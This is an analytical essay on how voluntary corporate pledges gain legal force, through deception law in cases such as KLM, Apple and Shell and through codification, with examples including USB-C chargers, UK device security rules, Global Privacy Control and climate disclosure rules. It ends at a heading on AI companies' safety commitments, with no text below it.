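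Politicians had reason to believe DuPont, because a company that commits its own money to a phase-out is more convincing than a lobbyist who says one is possible. DuPont also stood to gain from a global ban, which would force its competitors' customers to switch to substitutes. Its patents had expired and CFCs earned low margins, but it was well ahead of those competitors in developing substitutes. Lyon reports that many people credited DuPont's decision for the stricter treaty, but the new science also gave governments reason to tighten the treaty, so it is hard to tell how much the promise added.

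A company that has already cut its emissions may also want a law that rewards it for doing so. The aluminium producer Alcoa cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 22.5 percent below their 1990 level and decided to testify in favour of mandatory climate legislation. It wanted any emissions permit system to take past cuts into account. The Bush administration gave more companies the same hope by promising them credit for early cuts if mandatory limits ever came. The credits would be worthless without a law, so every company that earned them had a reason to support one.

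Lyon distinguishes a single company that promises more than its competitors from a whole industry that promises together. The single company may gain from a law that imposes the same costs on its competitors, while the industry usually wants to avoid regulation. A former president of the American chemical industry's trade association called Responsible Care "the industry's franchise to operate". Similarly, in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, promises weakened support for regulation most when the whole industry took part.

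American climate policy shows the limits of the more hopeful view. In 2003 Lyon saw a growing group of companies with a stake in mandatory limits on greenhouse gases, and large energy users were divided over whether to resist them. Congress has still not passed a national cap on emissions.

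## When a public promise can be enforced in court

Existing laws can give a voluntary promise some legal force. A company that breaks a public promise has rarely broken a contract, because the public gave nothing in return. But it may have misled its customers or investors, which is illegal even if the promise was voluntary.

### What makes a promise deceptive

American law bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

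Courts treat a company's promise as a statement that the company intends, when it makes the promise, to keep it. That statement is false if the company had no such intention, but not just because it later breaks the promise. An English judge remarked in 1885 that a man's state of mind is as much a fact as his digestion. The more precise the promise, the easier it is to prove that the company didn't intend to keep it.

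| Sentence | What a claimant would have to show | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "We care about your privacy" | That the words claim anything definite | Very hard, since American courts usually dismiss such phrases as "puffery" |
| "We aim to be net zero by 2050" | That the company had no real intention or no workable plan | Possible, with evidence such as budgets and investment plans |
| "This product is carbon neutral" | That the product's emissions are not fully balanced today | Easiest, because outsiders can check the figures and the offsets |

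In 2014 the FTC brought a case against Snapchat over promises the company had made to users. No law required Snapchat to make messages disappear, but it told users that their messages would disappear for ever, and the FTC alleged that recipients could easily save them. Snapchat also said in its privacy policy that the app did not track users' location, while the Android version was sending location data to an analytics company. Snapchat settled, accepting a ban on misrepresenting its privacy practices and 20 years of outside monitoring, but paid no fine.

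The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek large penalties from a company that breaks a settlement order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of sharing information that it had told users they could keep private. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the order. The FTC's case against the privacy certifier TRUSTe rested on the same law. California has since barred large AI developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their own safety frameworks.

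### Promises to investors

Investors who sue for securities fraud in the United States have to prove more than the FTC does. They must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something material, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. Since 1995 a federal statute has protected many forecasts by listed companies if the forecasts come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. A net zero target for 2050 published with such warnings is therefore hard to challenge in these suits.

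Statements about what a company already does have less protection. In 2023 the asset manager DWS paid $19 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had led clients to believe it was following its own policy on environmental and social factors in investment when it had not adequately done so. ExxonMobil won a similar case in 2019, in which New York State accused it of telling investors that it used one cost of carbon in its planning while using a lower one internally. After a trial, the judge found no proof that this would have misled a reasonable investor.

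### KLM and the risk of being vague

European consumer law is stricter about vague claims. Fossielvrij NL, a Dutch campaign group, sued the airline KLM over 19 advertisements. Under Dutch rules based on an EU directive, a company must prove that its claims are correct, and an unexplained word such as "sustainable" can mislead. Amsterdam District Court (2024) found 15 of the 19 misleading.

Several of the 15 contained no definite promise. A billboard at Schiphol airport showed a child on a swing and invited travellers to join KLM in creating a more sustainable future, without explaining how flying with KLM would help. KLM had called a passenger flight on synthetic kerosene an important milestone, but told the court that no such flights had followed and none were planned. Under the name CO2ZERO, it let passengers pay towards tree planting or alternative fuel. The court objected that these payments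 had a marginal effect and no direct link to the emissions of the passenger's own flight.

One of the advertisements the court allowed was a table of KLM's emissions from 2005 to 2020, with an ambition for 2030. The figures supported the accompanying claim that emissions had steadily fallen. Precise claims therefore add legal risk when a company can't support them, but a company with good figures may be safer publishing them than advertising with an image such as a child on a swing.

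The court said KLM may advertise its ambitions if it does so honestly and concretely. A Paris court applied similar reasoning to the oil company TotalEnergies in October 2025. It found that the company had misled consumers by advertising its ambition to be carbon neutral by 2050 while expanding oil and gas production, and ordered the company to remove the claims.

KLM's penalty was light. The court declared the 15 advertisements unlawful and ordered KLM to pay about €18,000 in costs. It saw no need to ban advertisements that KLM had already withdrawn, and rejected a demand for corrections partly because it expected the press to cover the case. KLM said it had not used the advertisements for a long time, according to TravMagazine. In a press release from ClientEarth, an environmental law group, one campaigner said that new greenwashing campaigns appear faster than courts can stop the old ones.

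### "Climate neutral" products in Germany

In June 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered the sweet maker Katjes to stop advertising its products as "climate neutral" without explaining what the phrase meant. Katjes had claimed in a trade paper that it had made all its products climate neutral since 2021. Its factories still emitted carbon dioxide, and it paid for climate projects to make up for this. The court held that readers could take the phrase to mean either cutting emissions or offsetting them, so the advertisement itself had to say which, and a link to a website was not enough.

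From 2023, Apple advertised some models of its watch as its first "CO2 neutral" product, using eucalyptus plantations in Paraguay to offset the emissions it had not eliminated. The environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe sued, and in August 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court banned the claim in Germany. Nextpit's *Germany Isn’t Buying Apple’s Green Apple Watch Pitch* explains that the project had secured only a quarter of the land permanently and leased most of the rest until 2029, while consumers might expect the offsets to last until 2050. Apple could face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

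Apple could still appeal when the court announced its decision. Apple told reporters that the court had "broadly upheld our rigorous approach to carbon neutrality", according to Insurance Journal's *Apple Watch Not a ‘CO2-Neutral Product,’ German Court Finds* (2025). The main problem with Apple's claim was the short leases, so a company with longer ones might have won.

### The EU ban on offset-based claims

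Since 27 September 2026, under the Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive, companies in the EU may not use offsets to claim that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on the climate. This applies whatever the quality of the offsets, so longer leases on forest land would no longer make such a claim lawful. A company may still advertise that it pays for a forest project, as long as it doesn't use the project to make claims about the product's effect on the climate.

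The directive puts these claims on a list of practices that are always unfair, so a claimant no longer has to show that a particular advertisement would mislead the average consumer. It also restricts general terms such as "eco-friendly". Claims to consumers about future environmental performance, such as "we aim to be net zero by 2050", need a public, detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets, which an independent expert regularly checks.

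Gros (2026) points out in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies still have no clear way to prove their environmental claims. A companion law would have set rules for checking them, but negotiations stalled in 2025. This is a serious problem for a company whose detergent is less harmful to the environment, but it hardly affects the ban on offset-based claims, which applies however good the evidence is.

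The directive has applied for only ten weeks, which is too short to measure its effect on advertising. Some companies changed their language in advance. ESG Dive reported in 2025 that Apple was phasing out the term "carbon neutral" generally, a change in line with the directive. EEB's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a statement by a federation of environmental groups, urged governments to apply the directive promptly. According to EEB, three in four products on the EU market carry a green claim, and more than half of these claims are vague, misleading or unfounded. Repeating that count in a year or two would show more about the law's effect than counting lawsuits.

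### Shell's target as a defence

Courts can use deception law to stop a false advertisement, but not to make a company cut its emissions. The Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie has sought such cuts in its case against Shell. In 2021 a district court ordered Shell to cut its net emissions, including those of its customers, by 45 percent from their 2019 level by 2030. The court based its order on the general duty of care in Dutch law, not on any promise by Shell. That duty covers harmful conduct that no specific rule forbids.

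The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order but agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions. The court derived this duty partly from international guidelines for responsible business that Shell had endorsed. But Shell's own emissions target helped its defence. Shell had promised to halve its Scope 1 and 2 emissions from their 2016 level by 2030, which equals a 48 percent cut from 2019 and goes further than Milieudefensie's demand. It had repeated this target in filings with the American securities regulator, and had already cut these emissions by 31 percent by the end of 2023. The court saw no sign that Shell was about to break its duty, so it had no reason to issue an order on these emissions.

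Milieudefensie objected that Shell had weakened its targets before, but the court did not think this was enough to show that Shell would miss this one. The result resembles pre-emption by pledge, except that the pledge helped Shell avoid a court order rather than a law. The ruling also gives Shell a reason to keep its promise, because abandoning the target would weaken its defence in any later case.

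Most of Shell's emissions fall under Scope 3. The court found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a single company should cut these emissions. It also thought an order would be ineffective, because Shell could comply by giving up its trade in other producers' fuel, and competitors would take over that trade.

The Dutch Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie (2026) argues that the appeal court used a broad standard to find that Shell had a duty, and then a much narrower one to decide what the duty required. Shell replies that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on a company, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). The court's independent adviser is expected to publish an opinion in late 2026 or early 2027, and the court to rule in the second or third quarter of 2027, according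 to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026). Milieudefensie filed another lawsuit in April 2026 over Shell's plans to produce more gas, according to NL Times' *NGO files lawsuit against Shell over plans to expand natural gas production* (2026).

Courts elsewhere are divided. In May 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice declined to impose climate duties on BMW and Mercedes-Benz, Chambers notes. A month later a Paris court ordered TotalEnergies to account for its customers' emissions, according to Euronews. But that ruling applied a French statute that requires large companies to identify and prevent serious harm, so it is not a precedent for enforcing a voluntary pledge.

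### Whether legal risk makes companies go quiet

Companies may promise less if their promises can lead to lawsuits. The Amsterdam judges refused to ban advertisements "similar" to the 15 unlawful ones because an unclear ban could have a "chilling effect" and stop KLM from making lawful statements. Before losing the German lawsuit, Apple complained that the case would discourage companies from acting on the climate.

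Legal pressure can also weaken a promise directly. The meat company JBS had pledged to reach net zero by 2040, and New York's attorney general sued it for misleading consumers. In 2025 JBS agreed to pay $1.1 million and to describe net zero as a goal instead of a pledge, which is more accurate but commits the company to less.

The best-known figures on such silence, known as "greenhushing", come from the climate consultancy South Pole. In its 2022 survey of about 1,200 companies, nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise their science-based targets. In a survey it published in 2024, 58 percent said they were cutting back their climate communications. South Pole sells carbon credits and advice, so it benefits when companies feel free to make climate claims. The surveys also don't distinguish fear of lawsuits from other motives, such as avoiding political attacks in the United States.

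Companies can stay silent about their sustainability work even when they face no legal threat. *Greenhushing* (Font, Elgammal and Lamond, 2017) compared the websites of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District with audits of their sustainability practices. The websites mentioned only 30 percent of the businesses' sustainability measures, largely because the owners thought guests wanted to enjoy their holiday without hearing about such measures.

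Researchers could use the EU directive for a better test by comparing companies that sell mainly to European consumers with similar companies that don't, before and after September 2026. They should count statements in annual reports separately from advertisements, because a company that drops a slogan from its packaging may still publish its target for investors.

When legal risk discourages some companies from making firm pledges, the firm pledges that remain may be more reliable. Suppose a firm pledge brings a company $5 million of goodwill and a vague one $2 million, and that missing a firm pledge leads to $20 million in legal costs. A company with a 5 percent chance of missing expects to gain $4 million from a firm pledge, so it still makes one. A company with a 30 percent chance expects to lose $1 million, so it makes a vague one instead. Without the legal risk, both would make firm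 pledges. If the two types of company are equally common, the legal risk raises the share of firm pledges that are kept from 82.5 to 95 percent, which gives the public more reason to believe them.

The weakness of this argument is that the company with a 30 percent chance of missing its target may be more ambitious, and may cut its emissions by more even if it falls short. Courts and lawmakers can reduce this problem by penalising companies for promising without a serious plan, rather than simply for falling short. The EU directive takes this approach to claims about the future, and the KLM ruling is consistent with it.

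The harm done when companies stop making promises also depends on what those promises would have achieved. Research has not established that the average climate pledge cuts emissions, so fewer pledges would not necessarily mean higher emissions. But a company that says nothing gives outsiders no target to check. Milieudefensie needed Shell's published targets to show that Shell had weakened them.

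## How voluntary standards become law

Courts can enforce a voluntary promise only against the company that made it. A legislature can extend the obligation to competitors by turning a voluntary standard or promise into a binding rule, which is called codification.

Lawmakers have turned voluntary standards into law in at least four ways. They can replace a promise that fell short with a binding rule, as the EU did after the carmakers' agreement. They can copy all or part of a voluntary code into law. They can also require companies to obey a technical signal that was previously only a request, or adopt a reporting standard that a private body wrote. The EU's codes on hate speech and disinformation are not quite examples of this, because platforms may still refuse to sign them.

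| Route | Voluntary version | Binding version |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a promise that fell short | EU agreement on phone chargers, 2009 | USB-C directive, from December 2024 |
| Copying a code | UK code for connected devices, 2018 | Three security rules, from April 2024 |
| Enforcing a signal | Do Not Track, from 2009 | Global Privacy Control in California, from January 2021 |
| Adopting a reporting standard | Climate task force's recommendations, 2017 | UK rules from 2021, EU rules from the 2024 financial year |

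### Phone chargers

Before 2009 most phones worked only with their maker's own charger. More than 30 types of charger were on the market, according to RPA's *Common charger 2.0* (2019), a consultancy study published by the industry body DigitalEurope. The European Commission asked manufacturers for a voluntary solution "so as to avoid legislation", in the words of EUbusiness' *EU harmonisation of mobile phone chargers* (2009). In June 2009 the producers of about 90 percent of the phones sold in the EU agreed to a voluntary solution, according to an Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2013).

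Under the European Commission's *MoU regarding Harmonisation of a Charging Capability for Mobile Phones* (2009), manufacturers agreed to make phones that could charge from any standard charger with a Micro-USB plug. They could leave at any time with immediate effect, and could keep their own sockets if they made an adaptor available. The agreement was due to end in 2012, but manufacturers extended it until 2014.

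According to an internal European Commission note (2020), the agreement cut the number of charging solutions from more than 30 to two. That count combines the old and new USB connectors, so a family with phones of different ages might still have needed three cables. Still, this was a large change in a few years, and it covered nearly the whole market.

Some of the reduction in charger types would have happened anyway. According to the agreement, some manufacturers already used Micro-USB, and the mobile operators' trade association had announced its own plan for a common Micro-USB charger four months earlier. Manufacturers sell much the same phones around the world, so researchers have no unaffected group to compare them with, and nobody can say how many of the 30 types would have disappeared without the agreement.

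Apple used the adaptor exception from the start. In 2009 its spokesman said the company was committed to its own connector and that the agreement "will not require us to change it", techpartner.news reported. The iPhone 5 came out in 2012 with a new Apple connector, so its owners still needed a different cable from other phone users, and the adaptor cost European customers about €20. In a reply prepared for people who complained, European Commission officials (2012) said that Apple complied with the agreement and that the Commission could not interfere in a private company's pricing.

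The Commission then spent years trying to get a better promise. In 2018 seven companies, including Apple, offered to move to USB-C, a newer connector, but wanted the option of using their own socket on the phone. The Commission thought this inadequate and proposed a law in 2021. Since 28 December 2024, new phones, tablets, cameras and many other portable devices sold in the EU have needed a USB-C port if they charge by cable, and an adaptor no longer counts. Laptops followed in April 2026. Apple had argued that a compulsory connector would hold back innovation, but it switched the iPhone to USB-C in 2023, more than a year before the deadline.

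If the law had come 15 years earlier, in 2009, instead of the voluntary agreement, it would probably have required Micro-USB, which is now obsolete, because USB-C did not exist until 2014. The agreement let manufacturers change connectors as technology improved, and most did so without being told to. Under the directive, the Commission can update the required connector, but companies can no longer try out a better one on European customers first. The agreement therefore seems to have been worthwhile in its early years. The case for waiting to legislate was much weaker after 2014, when the agreement had lapsed and Apple was the main company still using its own connector.

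The directive also requires anyone who sells a phone with a charger to offer the same phone without one. The manufacturers expected their agreement to reduce the environmental impact of redundant chargers, but none of them committed to selling phones without a charger.

### Connected devices in Britain

In October 2018 the British government published a code of practice with 13 guidelines for makers of internet-connected products such as cameras, doorbells and toys. The top three were that manufacturers should not give every device the same default password, should tell people how to report a security flaw, and should keep the software updated.

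Compliance with the guideline on reporting flaws is the easiest to measure, because a reporting policy has to be public to be useful. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, commissioned yearly surveys of several hundred manufacturers around the world. About 10 percent had a policy in 2018, 13 percent in 2019, 19 percent in 2020 and 27 percent in 2022. At that pace, it would have taken about 17 more years for every manufacturer to have one.

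Publishing an email address for security researchers takes little effort, although somebody then has to read the messages. If only about a quarter of companies did this, there is little reason to think they were following the more demanding guidelines. The code may not have caused the increase, either. Many of the companies surveyed had no particular reason to read British guidance, and those that did knew from 2019 that the government was planning a law.

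The law took effect on 29 April 2024 and covers only part of the code. It bans universal default passwords and requires manufacturers to publish a way to report flaws. Its third rule, on security updates, is weaker than the guideline it came from. The code called for manufacturers to provide updates, but the law requires them only to state clearly the minimum period for which they will do so, and that period can be any length.

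The other ten guidelines remain voluntary. They include encrypting sensitive data and making it easy for people to delete their personal information. Lawmakers had some reason to leave them out. An inspector can check a password or a published date in minutes, but could argue for weeks about whether a device is "resilient to outages". However, the rules that are easy to enforce may not be the ones that matter most to security.

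The law added fines of up to £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It also applies to importers and retailers, so a foreign manufacturer that ignored the code in 2018 can now lose its British distributors.

Some of the omitted guidelines are becoming law in the EU. European standards bodies turned the British code into a technical standard, and the EU has since passed its Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to fix flaws and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Most of its obligations are due to apply from December 2027.

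### Why websites ignored Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting that added a short message to every web page request, asking the site not to track the user. The idea dates from 2009. The US Federal Trade Commission endorsed it a year later, and supporters proposed it as an alternative to regulation, according to the digital rights group EFF. Safari and Firefox offered the setting in 2011, but websites kept tracking users.

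In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represents the online advertising industry, promised to honour the Do Not Track signal within a year. It made the promise at the White House event where the administration announced a "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights". The industry never kept the promise, according to an article published by IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists. A few companies, such as Twitter, Pinterest and Medium, honoured the signal, but the vast majority of companies that collect data through other people's websites did not.

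Part of the trouble was that "tracking" had no agreed definition. A user might think the signal would stop companies from collecting data, while an advertiser might think it ruled out only personalised advertisements. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, formed a group in 2011 to settle the matter. Two years later the group split between industry representatives and their opponents in a vote that "all but killed the effort" (The Register, 2013). The W3C closed the group in January 2019, explaining that "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019).

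Advertisers also objected when Microsoft switched the signal on by default in its browser. They argued that the signal then reflected Microsoft's preference and not the user's (Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues, 2025, *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?*). The argument has some merit, because a signal that every copy of a browser sends reveals little about the person using it. But websites had ignored the signal before Microsoft's decision in 2012, and they kept ignoring it after Microsoft reversed that decision in 2015.

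Websites also had little incentive to obey the Do Not Track signal, because a site that did would earn less from advertising, while competitors that ignored it would lose no revenue. California passed a law on Do Not Track in 2013, but it required websites only to disclose how they responded to the signal, so a site could comply by stating that it did nothing.

### How Global Privacy Control gained legal force

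Global Privacy Control (GPC) is technically much like Do Not Track, in that the browser sends a short message with each request. The main difference is that users who send the GPC message are exercising a right that already exists in law.

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 let residents tell companies to stop selling their personal information. Voters later extended this right to cover sharing the information for advertising that follows people from site to site. The state attorney general's rules of August 2020 required companies to accept a general browser setting as a valid request. A group of researchers, browser makers and publishers announced the Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal that October, and the attorney general confirmed in January 2021 that companies had to honour it. The designers built the signal to fit a law that already existed. Because the statute defined "sell"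 and "share", they did not have to settle what "tracking" meant.

GPC is also binding in Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon. It does less than many supporters of Do Not Track had hoped, because a website that receives the signal may still record what a visitor does on its own pages.

California began enforcing the rule with a case against the cosmetics retailer Sephora in August 2022. Penalties have since grown. In November 2026 the state's privacy agency fined FedEx $2.975 million. The company had failed to honour opt-out signals and its cookie controls didn't work properly, according to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026). CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) reports that a week later the agency fined Hertz $1.55 million and ordered the clothing company Filson to stop passing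 data from people's devices to advertising companies until it can show that it complies. These cases also involved other violations, so the fines were not for ignoring GPC alone.

### Whether websites obey the new signal

The largest study to follow the same websites over time is *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (2025), by Hausladen, Wang and colleagues. They sent the signal to 11,708 sites and read the codes that sites use to pass a visitor's choice to advertising companies. A site passed if every such code it used showed that the visitor had opted out.

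Two other tests looked for evidence of what companies did after receiving the opt-out signal. Consumer Reports' *Many Companies May Be Ignoring Opt-Out Requests Under State Privacy Laws* describes a check of whether advertisements from 40 online retailers still followed a shopper to other sites. In March 2026, the privacy firm webXray visited more than 7,000 sites from a Californian internet address and recorded whether they still set advertising cookies, small files that can identify a browser. 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out* gives webXray's overall result.

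| Test | Sign that a site obeyed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022, earlier study | Opt-out recorded in the site's code | 12% |
| December 2023, 3,226 sites | Opt-out recorded in all the site's codes | 44% |
| April 2024, 3,566 sites | The same | 45% |
| Consumer Reports, 40 retailers | No advertisements following the shopper | 70% |
| webXray, March 2026 | No advertising cookies | 45% |

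The two studies behind the rise from 12 to 44 percent chose their websites differently, so their figures are not directly comparable, though Hausladen and colleagues call the rise substantial. During the same period, California brought its first case, an amended law took effect, and suppliers of cookie-consent software added support for GPC, which could change the behaviour of many sites at once. No study has separated the effects of these changes, but the suppliers would have had little reason to add GPC support if no law required it.

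The 45 percent figure for April 2024 covers only the websites that used a code the researchers could read, about a third of those that seemed to sell or share data. If none of the rest honoured the signal, the overall rate would have been about 15 percent, but some may have honoured it in ways the test could not detect.

A correct code doesn't guarantee that anybody acts on it, either. *PrivAudit* (2026), a study of website privacy practices, cites an audit in which 90 percent of advertising and analytics domains never read the advertising industry's own opt-out interface. *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026), a briefing for the Californian regulator by Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, counts 223 outside companies that read GPC directly. Of these, 101 rely on GPC alone and 122 also use the advertising industry's interfaces.

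The webXray test has the opposite weakness, because a cookie does not prove that a company sold or shared anything. The firm found that Google set a cookie in 86 percent of cases despite the signal, Meta in 69 percent and Microsoft in 50 percent, according to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026). Microsoft replied that it needs some cookies for operational purposes, and Google that the audit misunderstood its products. webXray's founder, who used to work on cookie policy at Google, rejected that. Microsoft's objection is reasonable, but it doesn't address the finding that Meta's code never checked for the signal.

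Compliance with GPC is therefore poor for a legal duty nearly six years old, but it is still far better than compliance with Do Not Track, which only a handful of companies heeded in a decade.

Some failures have a technical cause. A web page loads in pieces, and the software that manages a visitor's choices often loads after the trackers, which may already have sent the data. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who took part in the regulator's briefing, pointed out that GPC avoids this problem because it reaches the site with the first request. On 4 December 2026 California's regulator proposed rules that would require companies to honour the signal before they deploy trackers that sell or share data, and it is taking comments until 20 January 2027 (CalPrivacy, 2026).

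From January 2027, browsers must also let Californians turn on such a signal, as Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo already do. If the most widely used browsers follow, many more people will probably send the signal and companies will lose more revenue by obeying it, which will make the next two years a harder test of the law than the last six.

### From a task force to mandatory climate reporting

In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial regulators of major economies, set up a task force on climate reporting under Michael Bloomberg. In 2017 the task force recommended that companies make 11 disclosures about how they govern, plan for, manage and measure climate risks. These include how a company's board oversees those risks and the company's Scope 1 and 2 emissions.

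Companies adopted the easier disclosures. The task force's last progress report, in 2023, found that 58 percent of the large companies it reviewed made at least five of the 11 disclosures for the 2022 financial year, up from 18 percent two years earlier. Only 4 percent made all 11. Several governments had begun to require the disclosures by then, so this growth was not entirely voluntary.

Britain acted early, and from 2021 its financial regulator required the largest listed companies to report in line with the recommendations or explain why they hadn't. In 2022 the government extended a version of this requirement to more than 1,300 large companies, including some unlisted ones.

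The EU issued non-binding guidelines in 2019 and passed a much broader law in 2022. The law's detailed standards include the topics the task force covered and add many more. Companies must report how they harm the climate as well as how climate change might harm them, which is what the task force had asked. An outside party must check what they report. The law would eventually have applied to about 50,000 companies.

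Meanwhile, the foundation behind the accounting rules used in most countries set up the International Sustainability Standards Board. In June 2023 the board issued a climate standard built on the 11 disclosures. The task force disbanded a few months later because it had done its job. The standard binds nobody until a government adopts it, but by 2025 more than 30 jurisdictions had adopted it or were preparing to.

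### The retreat from climate reporting

The EU started to narrow its rules before most companies had filed a report. The Commission proposed cuts in February 2025, and lawmakers first postponed reporting for companies that had not yet begun. The final version, adopted in early 2026, applies only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, which removes more than 80 percent of those originally covered. The remaining companies have fewer figures to report but must still cover the kinds of information that the task force recommended, so the EU has mostly given up its own additions and its wider coverage of companies.

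In 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted and then suspended climate disclosure rules that borrowed from the task force but left out Scope 3 emissions. According to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Rescind the Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), the SEC voted in March 2025, under new leadership, to stop defending the rules in court. On 29 May 2026, it proposed to abolish them.

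In its proposal to rescind the climate disclosure rules, the SEC calls them "a dramatic overreach of the Commission's statutory authority". Dewey (2026), in *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule*, explains the legal argument that the SEC may require only disclosures comparable to those Congress listed in the securities laws of the 1930s. If the courts accept this argument, a future commission could not simply bring the rules back. The SEC separately argues that the rules are bad policy.

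Public pension managers urged the SEC to keep its climate disclosure rules because the rules provide information that investors can't always get elsewhere (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). Without the rules, companies would fall back on general disclosure duties (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026, *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*). They would still have to disclose climate risks that are material to investors in their filings, but each company would decide for itself what is material and how to describe it.

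Duman (2026) notes in *SEC Climate Disclosure Rule Heads for Rescission as California's Reporting Deadline Arrives* that the comment period closed on 3 August 2026, days before a Californian deadline. California requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions, with Scope 3 to follow. Many of the companies that the SEC would release therefore still have to publish their emissions. A second Californian law refers to the task force's recommendations by name, but a federal appeals court blocked it in November 2025 while considering a challenge.

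Even when companies report, they disclose more about oversight than about action. Sustainability Online's *Majority of public firms failing to disclose climate transition plans, study suggests* (2026) describes a London School of Economics study of 10,000 companies. The typical company had some accountability and oversight for climate matters, but fewer than 10 percent disclosed evidence of carrying out a transition, such as aligning future investment with their climate goals. None of the disclosure rules requires a company to cut its emissions, so a company that accurately reports a large increase still complies.

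### What success stories can prove

A researcher testing whether voluntary standards make laws more likely would need to study standards that never led to a law and laws that had no voluntary forerunner, as well as cases like these. People who defend voluntary standards often cite such cases as proof that a promise can be the first step towards a law, but they choose them already knowing the outcome.

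Suppose a researcher lists 100 problems that a legislature might have dealt with over 20 years, with these invented results:

| | Law passed | No law | Share with a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard first | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| No voluntary standard | 15 | 45 | 25% |

Here voluntary standards make no difference to the chance of a law. Yet someone who studied only the ten cases in the top left corner could still write a convincing history of how the standard helped bring about the law in each one.

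No published study appears to have filled in such a table for corporate promises, though there are a few partial counts. Laws eventually covered three-quarters of what the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had first asked of its members. That is a high rate, but the public anger that led the industry to set up the programme could also have led to the laws.

Browser privacy tools provide another small sample. Of four that Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues describe, only GPC became binding. P3P, a standard from the early 2000s, let websites publish their privacy practices in a form that browsers could read, but it was complicated and its developers abandoned it. Do Not Track also failed. No law backs Advanced Data Protection Control, a European design from 2021. More such tools may become binding in the EU, where the Commission proposed in November 2025 to give automated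 privacy signals legal force, but the proposal's future was still uncertain in August 2026.

The result of any count also depends on its date. In 2019 the charger agreement looked like a voluntary success that needed no law, and privacy signals looked like a dead end. In 2023 climate disclosure would have been the world's best example of codification.

Laws can also influence promises. Aldy and colleagues cite research showing that companies with more ambitious emissions targets are more likely to operate in countries with ambitious carbon pricing. If companies promise more where they expect stricter laws, promises will tend to come before laws without causing them. In Britain, the government wrote the device code and was planning a law within a year, so the code was more an early draft of the law than an independent cause of it.

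A better study would take every voluntary standard launched in one place over a fixed period, say the EU between 2000 and 2010, and follow each for 15 years. It would match the problems these standards addressed with similar ones for which no industry had offered a standard. It would also record how long each law took to pass and whether it was stricter than the voluntary standard, because a standard that makes a weak law more likely may also make a strong one less likely.

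### Who gains when a leader's practice becomes a duty

A company that already follows a standard pays little when the standard becomes compulsory, while its competitors have to pay to comply. Suppose a security rule costs every manufacturer £200,000 in testing and paperwork. That is 10p per device for a company that sells 2 million devices a year, and £10 per device for one that sells 20,000. If the larger company has been doing the tests voluntarily, the law costs it nothing extra and may drive some of its competitors out of the market.

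This gives leading companies a reason to shape the standard and then support making it law. A law that helps them can still be good, since the small manufacturer's customers also deserve a secure device. But it is worth asking whether a cheaper rule would work as well. The British device rules are so modest that a cheaper version probably wouldn't. Detailed climate reporting is harder to justify for small companies, which was the EU's main argument for exempting most of them.

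The largest companies do not always benefit when a standard becomes law. The charger law favoured companies whose practice already matched the rule. Apple, by some measures the most successful phone maker in the world, had to give up a connector for which it collected licence fees from accessory makers. Its competitors had already adopted USB-C and hardly had to change.

The benefits of GPC depend on where a company gets its data. The law restricts selling and sharing personal information, so it should do less harm to a company that collects a lot of data through its own services than to one that has to buy it. Suppliers of compliance software gain customers. Auditors and consultants have also gained customers from climate reporting, and they lose business when lawmakers narrow the rules.

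### What changes when a standard becomes law

A voluntary standard can be stricter than a law because nobody is fined for missing it. Drafters who turn it into law tend to keep the parts that an inspector can check, as the British government did when it made three of 13 guidelines law. Companies may then treat the legal minimum as all that anyone expects of them. Researchers could test this in Britain by checking whether manufacturers have made progress on the other ten guidelines since April 2024.

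Lawmakers who adopt a private standard also have to decide what happens when it is revised. California's emissions law requires companies to follow the GHG Protocol's accounting standards, and the GHG Protocol is preparing a new edition. If the law follows each new edition automatically, a private body can change companies' legal duties without a vote, but if it stays with the old one, companies may have to keep two sets of figures. California's law allows the state's regulator to switch to a different standard starting in 2033.

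Companies may also respond differently to a standard once it has legal force. While the task force's recommendations were voluntary, a company that disliked one of the 11 disclosures could leave it out. When the disclosures became compulsory, the same company had a reason to lobby against them or sue. Opponents challenged the American rules in court within days of their adoption, although the rules required less than many large companies already published.

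## How AI companies have treated their safety commitments

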